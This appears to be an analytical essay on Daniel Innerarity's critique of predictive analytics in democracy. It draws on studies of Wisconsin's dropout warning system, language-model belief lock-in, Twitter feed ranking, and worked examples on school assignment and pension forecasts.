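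Causality seems to be the wrong word for what Innerarity wants to defend. Even if researchers proved that losing a job causes some people to steal, the presumption of innocence would still protect a man who lost his job yesterday, because he hasn't stolen anything. This version of the argument is stronger than his because better data cannot weaken it.

It is also narrower, because the presumption of innocence limits only what the state may do to people as punishment. A city could still use the same forecast to offer the man help finding work. Parole is a harder case, since a prisoner has already been convicted and a parole board has to consider the future whether or not it uses a tool such as COMPAS.

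Pre-emption also makes predictions harder to check. A bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid, and Ensign and colleagues note that hiring algorithms similarly get feedback only about people who were hired. The bank could lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. This would cost it some money, but without such a test it cannot know how many of its refusals were mistakes.

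### School dropout in Wisconsin

Innerarity's claim that prediction preserves the status quo depends on how people respond to the forecast. In the lending example, suppose the bank offered cheaper loans where it expected more defaults, and each point of θ moved the real rates half a point towards the average. The stable value would then be 4, and the default rates would be 24 and 16 percent instead of 26 and 14. The forecasts would be just as accurate, but the gap between the districts would be narrower.

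From 2012 Wisconsin used a Dropout Early Warning System to estimate whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time, and labelled each one low, moderate or high risk. The models used more than 40 features and learned from earlier cohorts. A high-risk label was supposed to bring a pupil extra help. If the help worked, the pupil would finish on time and the prediction would be wrong.

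Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated the system with data on about 215,000 pupils. The system ranked pupils well. Almost 97 percent of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70 percent of the high-risk group. To find out whether the labels themselves affected graduation, the researchers compared pupils whose scores were just above or just below a cut-off. These pupils are nearly alike except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off can be attributed to the label.

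Moving from moderate to high risk raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6, so the effect could be substantial or zero. One reason for the lack of a clear effect may be that the labels led to little action. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically collect data on how schools used them.

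The labels may also have harmed pupils. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former pupil objects that calling children high risk means "you're already labeling them" without giving them a chance. The estimates make a large average harm unlikely, at least for pupils near the cut-off. The ranking had a clearer problem. Perdomo and colleagues found that, among pupils with the same real chance of graduating, the system gave White pupils lower scores than non-White pupils, so a school working down the list would have helped the White pupils first.

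Their most useful result for Innerarity's argument came from a second, simpler model, which they trained only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local income. Of the 11 percent of pupils that this model ranked as most at risk, 68 percent graduated on time, compared with 61 percent of those picked by a model that also used individual data. Because many pupils in both groups did not graduate on time, the researchers argue that helping either group would raise the state's graduation rate by about the same amount. However, the simpler model would miss some struggling pupils in good schools.

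Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is finding measures that work, since identifying the pupils who need help is easy. This fits Innerarity's complaint that prediction records inequality without explaining why it exists. But they reached their conclusion by analysing past data, and it gives politicians a good reason to change how they fund schools.

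### Language models and users' beliefs

Language models can create a different kind of feedback. Developers train a model on what people write, users adopt some ideas from its answers, and developers train the next version on what those users write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop can entrench beliefs, including false ones, and reduce the variety of views.

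Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and also listens to the adviser, which bases its advice on everybody's current beliefs. People treat the advice as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice, and then again in every round. If λ₁ is the weight the adviser gives to each person and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the adviser, the group becomes confident in a false answer whenever

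(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, lock-in occurs if both weights are above 0.1. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users, and the researchers acknowledge that both could pull people away from lock-in.

They also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions on four contested topics taken from a Reddit forum. Another copy of the model played an expert who summarised the group's views and reported them back. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group ended up near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic, including one where opinions had started in two camps with an average close to the middle. The result supports Innerarity's worry about narrowing, but not his view that such systems prolong the past, because the group reached a consensus it had never had before. But real people differ from copies of one language model, which may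 all tend to defer to an expert.

Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of real conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured the variety of users' ideas about morality, politics and religion, and checked whether the trend changed when a new version replaced an old one. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three replacements they could examine. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active individuals, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

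The researchers call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. Other things may have changed at the same time, and the researchers had no data showing that users took their ideas from the model. They propose randomised experiments in which some people see altered chatbot answers and others do not.

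## Why Innerarity thinks democracy needs an open future

Innerarity would object to a government letting a forecast settle a political question even if the forecast were accurate and changed nobody's behaviour. In the last part of his 2023 article, he argues that predictive analytics conflicts with politics because it gives the past too much weight and encourages people to think of the future as something that will happen to them instead of something they choose.

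Innerarity also objects to relying on the past for democratic reasons, separate from his concerns about accuracy. He argues that in a liberal democracy, expectations about the future should leave room for what people freely decide, whereas predictive systems base them on what people did before. For example, a woman who has voted for the same party for thirty years has every right to abandon it tomorrow, but a campaign that classifies her as a safe vote has stopped trying to persuade her.

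Innerarity fears that people who have a numerical forecast of the future will stop discussing what future they want. Suppose a regional government forecasts that a village school with 60 pupils will have 25 in ten years. The villagers then know what to expect if families keep leaving as they have. But they still have to decide whether they want a village with children in it, and what they would pay for the houses and the bus line that might keep families there.

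Innerarity concedes that predictive analytics does not prescribe a particular future or prevent anyone from imagining another. His claim is therefore about habits of thought, and he offers no evidence that forecasts change them in this way. Forecasts can also have the opposite effect, as when villagers who had never discussed the school start demanding a bus line once they see the figure of 25.

### From a statistical norm to a social one

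Innerarity also argues that prediction tends to turn common behavior into a requirement. A bank's files might show that borrowers with permanent jobs repay more often than freelancers. The bank then charges freelancers more, which gives employees a reason not to go freelance. The pattern in the old files now works like a rule, even though no parliament has debated it.

Innerarity argues that the bank judges which differences matter, even if the difference it records already exists, because people always build such systems for a purpose, such as finding customers or voters. He takes an example from the data journalist Meredith Broussard. A model trained on the Titanic's passenger list will find that first-class passengers were more likely to survive. An insurer could conclude that first-class passengers should pay less for travel insurance, which would penalise the others for not being rich.

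Innerarity calls this conclusion socially absurd, but insurers charge young drivers more because they have more accidents, and many people accept that. The example does show that no one can work out from the survival rates which price is fair.

Innerarity also draws on Hannah Arendt, the German-American political theorist, who held that people can begin something new that earlier events did not determine. She saw this ability as central to politics. Innerarity argues that predictive systems leave out such beginnings and so "depoliticize the social". Citizens founding a party, for example, want to know what they could achieve together. Even if a statistician could describe their new beginning as simply an event with a low probability, the failure rate of earlier parties would give them only part of the answer.

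### Democracy and not knowing

In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, Innerarity (2023) gives a more general reason for keeping the future open. He considers a decision political when it is still unclear what people should do after they have gathered the evidence, heard the experts and run the calculations.

One cause is ambiguity. People can read the same situation in several reasonable ways, and they often disagree about what the problem is before they disagree about the solution. *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica* (Innerarity, 2024) illustrates this with the system that assigns pupils to schools in New York City. The system could satisfy as many families' preferences as possible or aim for a balanced social mix in each school, and there are good reasons for both.

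A small calculation makes the point clearer. Let P be the share of families who get their first choice and M a measure of social mix from 0 to 1, and suppose the city wants the plan with the highest value of

λP + (1 − λ)M

where λ is the weight it gives to family choice. If plan A has P = 0.9 and M = 0.4, and plan B has P = 0.7 and M = 0.8, then A wins whenever λ is above 2/3 and B wins whenever it is below. A computer can find both plans and the tipping point. But somebody has to choose λ, and parents who agree on every fact may still disagree about it.

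Innerarity also makes a technical argument that newer AI has weakened. He writes that algorithms follow a binary logic and struggle with context, and that a machine needs an enormous number of pictures to learn what a cat is, while a child needs two. He says these limits will remain however far the technology develops, but language models now routinely interpret ambiguous sentences in context. The school example doesn't depend on this argument, because the parents would still disagree even if a machine understood both aims perfectly.

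Innerarity also stresses that politics is contingent. He borrows the political scientist Adam Przeworski's description of democracy as "organized uncertainty". Przeworski was thinking mainly of competition under known rules, in which parties can lose and nobody can fix the result beforehand. This kind of uncertainty remains even when forecasts are accurate. If every poll correctly predicts a landslide, the voters have still decided the election and could have decided it differently. A dictator's whims may be impossible to predict, but they give citizens no power. An open future in the democratic sense therefore depends much more on who can change the outcome than on whether anyone can predict it.

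Innerarity writes in the paper, "Democracy exists because of not knowing." He reasons that if someone had a reliable method for finding the right answer, there would be less need for criticism, opposition and changes of government. Since nobody has one, he concludes that laypeople rather than experts should have the last word.

Taken alone, this argument would weaken the case for democracy every time knowledge improved. If a computer regularly designed better pension reforms than parliament did, ignorance would no longer be a reason to leave pensions to parliament. Innerarity's second argument would hold even then. In the same paper he says that democracy usually produces better decisions than its rivals but owes its legitimacy to popular authorisation. In *Defensa y crítica* he says outright that the ultimate argument for democracy is "decisional" and not epistemic, meaning it rests on the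 citizens' power to decide, whether they use it well or badly.

### How AI can erode what it cannot replace

Innerarity argues that AI threatens democracy, but also that it is "epistemically impossible" for AI to take democracy over. The two claims are mostly compatible, because by "epistemically impossible" he means that a take-over would not come about through machines becoming better at politics. It could still happen as an "inappropriate substitution", in which people gave a system a task it was not fully competent to perform and lost something as a result.

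New York could make such a substitution without anyone noticing. If a contractor set λ at 0.8 and the city never discussed it, the system would still assign every pupil to a school and appear to work, but parents would have lost a decision that was theirs to make.

The explanation makes the paper's thesis more modest than its title. It also makes the thesis hard to test, since Innerarity could call any take-over inappropriate, even one that went well. He says that AI would do the job with less "effectiveness or legitimacy". Researchers can test the claim about effectiveness by measuring whether an automated system makes worse decisions about hospital budgets, for example, but they can't test legitimacy this way, because no measurement could show that the system had the right to make those decisions.

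### The democracy of recommendations

A defender of automated government could propose to solve the school problem by inferring λ from data about what parents want. This is the idea behind the democracy of recommendations. Innerarity told UOC that it would bring to politics the kind of system Amazon uses to suggest products. He considers it more utopian than the algorithmic decision-making governments already practise, though he suspects some people with technological power dream of it.

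In *Defensa y crítica*, Innerarity takes the appeal of governing by prediction seriously. Digital traces are detailed, people often don't know what they want, and a government that read the traces well could respond to each citizen's needs. He calls this a comfortable paternalism. The drawback is that it puts what people want ahead of what they would like to want. For example, someone who watches videos until two in the morning may wish she went to bed at eleven, but a system that learns from her viewing will offer her another video.

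Traces also don't distinguish what people choose as consumers from what they want as citizens. A man may buy the cheapest shirt in the shop and vote for a law that would make such shirts more expensive, because he wants every manufacturer to pay decent wages. His purchases record what he did under the present rules but reveal little about which rules he would prefer. For Innerarity, members of a democratic society must be able to examine their preferences, compare them with other people's and change them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, a report for UNESCO, Innerarity (2024) also describes true freedom as including the aspiration to alter one's past self.

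### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how far the traces people leave online differ from what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, whose main feed ranked posts by predicting what each user would click on, share or linger over. For each participant, they collected the top ten tweets from this feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the participant whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

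Participants rated tweets from the predictive feed slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary), but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Its political tweets were also much angrier. Milli and colleagues point out that Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this feed. So behaviour was a poor guide to what people wanted in politics, the area Innerarity cares about, though it was a passable guide in general. The gap was small, however, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall.

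The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets each participant said they wanted. It contained less anger and partisanship, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the participant's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a real platform might do better.

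This result complicates Innerarity's argument. He told UOC that the way to find out what people want is to rely on what they say rather than infer it. A quick answer about a tweet is explicit but hardly a considered political judgement, and a feed that follows such answers may shield people from the disagreement that would make them reconsider. His argument depends on people deliberating as well as being asked what they want.

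Better design may also remove part of the problem. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring those less hostile to the other side, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment in which a feed gave less prominence to extremely active posters and to posts likely to be toxic. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. In both cases a ranking system still determined what people saw, but its designers had given it a different aim, which fits Innerarity's view that the choice of aims is the political part.

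### Probability, freedom and habit

Innerarity's table of missing concepts lists "determinism" as the way prediction proceeds in a democracy, although he also writes that predictive techniques provide only the probability of a certain future. A loan applicant with an 8 percent risk of default, for example, has a 92 percent chance of repaying. The best defence of the word "determinism" is that institutions often treat probabilities as certainties when they act. Once a bank has refused the applicant because her risk is above its threshold, her 92 percent chance of repaying no longer helps her. But this is a reason to criticise thresholds and refusals, and the criticism would not apply to a government that published the full range of its forecasts.

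People can also be predictable without being unfree. A judge who never takes bribes is easy to predict, and nobody thinks she is less free because of it. Innerarity accepted part of this when he told Silverio that people are generally predictable but must keep open the possibility of breaking with their earlier behaviour. A person can have that possibility without ever using it. His call in the article for "a space of indeterminism and chance" is less careful, because chance alone gives nobody control. A citizen needs to be able, in practice, to act differently without an old record counting against her for ever.

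Voters and institutions also carry the past forward, which is a further difficulty for Innerarity's argument. Many people vote as their parents did, officials follow precedent, and constitutions bind current legislators to rules made by earlier ones. Innerarity concedes much of this. In his UNESCO report, he says that leaving decisions to voters does not necessarily produce free choice, because their behaviour often follows ingrained social norms. In *Defensa y crítica*, he writes that automated decisions can inherit all the pathologies of bureaucracy.

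Innerarity can reply that citizens know how to challenge older institutions. They can read a constitution and campaign to amend it, and they can ask an official for reasons. He told UOC that a bureaucrat might or might not explain a decision, but that machines would struggle to do so. That is true of only some systems. A credit score with a dozen published weights is easier to inspect than a loan officer's intuition. A ministry could also change the score in an afternoon, while a constitutional amendment may take years.

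In the UOC interview, the political scientist Ana Sofía Cardenal asked Innerarity whether the fully autonomous, reflective citizen was a useful fiction, given that radio and television had also influenced people's opinions. He talked about exaggerated hopes and fears of technology and didn't answer the question. When she asked the same about deliberative democracy, he agreed that it was a fiction, but said it helped to limit the mere adding up of interests, which often harms the people concerned. This is a reasonable defence of an ideal, but in making it he gives up any claim that democracies were good at deliberating before algorithms arrived.

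### Forecasts that widen choice

Climate and pension policy would be impossible without forecasts, and Innerarity's older complaint about short-sighted governments assumes that somebody can see further than the next election. In a pension system where today's workers pay for today's pensioners, the contribution rate has to be

c = r × (pensioners / workers)

where r is the average pension as a share of the average wage. With r at 60 percent and three workers per pensioner, workers pay 20 percent of their wages. If a demographic forecast says that there will be only two workers per pensioner in 2050, they will have to pay 30 percent. Alternatively, the country could cut pensions to 40 percent of the average wage, or raise the retirement age until there are three workers per pensioner again.

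The forecast comes from past data, since most of the people who will retire by 2050 are already working. But it doesn't determine which option the country should take, and without it voters might not learn that they had a choice until the cheaper options had gone. Innerarity can accept all this, because the 2023 article ends with the claim that a turbulent world needs "more and better predictions". He objects instead to estimating which option voters would prefer and then treating the estimate as their decision.

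Innerarity's argument is weaker when he says that systems which took human creativity and rebellion into account would be less deterministic "but undoubtedly more accurate". If so, his objection is to poor models, not to prediction itself. The gain in accuracy could also be quite small. Suppose that one in ten of a party's loyal voters deserts it, and nobody can tell which ones. A model that gives every voter a 100 percent chance of staying loyal has a Brier score of 0.1, and a model that gives each of them a 90 percent chance scores 0.09, which is only slightly better. The second model's probabilities reflect the uncertainty better, but it still can't identify which voters will leave.

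A model that could predict protests could do more harm to democracy than one that couldn't, because a government could use it to stop them before they began. Innerarity would do better to drop the promise of accuracy, because his democratic argument doesn't need it and applies most strongly to predictions that are right.

### Preferences that nobody has expressed yet

Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, raises a similar worry about public knowledge. AI systems learn from past human data, but democratic life often depends on knowledge that people have never put into words and preferences they have not yet revealed. If these systems increasingly shape what the public believes and pays attention to, public knowledge may become partly a product of earlier AI output. Wihbey calls this "epistemic anachronism" and looks for it in journalism, content moderation and polling. Coeckelbergh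 (2025), in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, includes epistemic anachronism in an overview of the risks of language models.

Polling shows what Wihbey's idea adds to Innerarity's. A newspaper might ask a language model to answer as a thousand voters would, to save the cost of interviewing them. The model may do well on taxes, which people have argued about for decades. But it has no opinions to draw on about a proposal that became public yesterday, so it will extend old ones. An ordinary poll would also find many people without a settled view, but the pollster can ask them again after a month of debate. Wihbey calls for modesty in how models are designed and in norms that remind people how incomplete AI's judgements are.

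### What Innerarity proposes

In the 2023 article, Innerarity proposes a change in thinking more than a change in law. He asks people who use predictions to interpret them, remember their limits and the context they came from, and leave room for indeterminacy. He considers this more important than additional computing power. He told UOC that democratic AI would need explicit human intervention, including political intervention, over a system's entire life cycle. That would mean involving people in choosing its purpose and data as well as in responding to doubtful results.

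He makes his most specific recommendations in the UNESCO report. He wants audits of algorithms, decisions that the people affected can understand and contest, and independent oversight that begins before a system goes into use. He argues that fines come too late, since the damage is often hard to undo, and that large companies can easily pay them. He also wants citizens to take part in governing AI and parliamentary committees for the future to keep regulation from becoming obsolete.

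These are sensible measures, but most of them would suit any automated system, including one that makes no predictions. An official deciding whether to buy a fraud-detection system would learn that she should have it audited and allow appeals, but not what error rate to accept, which records to exclude, or whether there are predictions the state should never make about a citizen.

Innerarity's proposal to protect room for indeterminacy is the one that belongs most clearly to his own argument, but also the one he leaves vaguest. A concrete version might resemble existing US law, under which credit bureaus must generally stop reporting a bankruptcy after ten years, even though the record might still help a bank predict default. Legislators accepted somewhat worse predictions so that people could start again.
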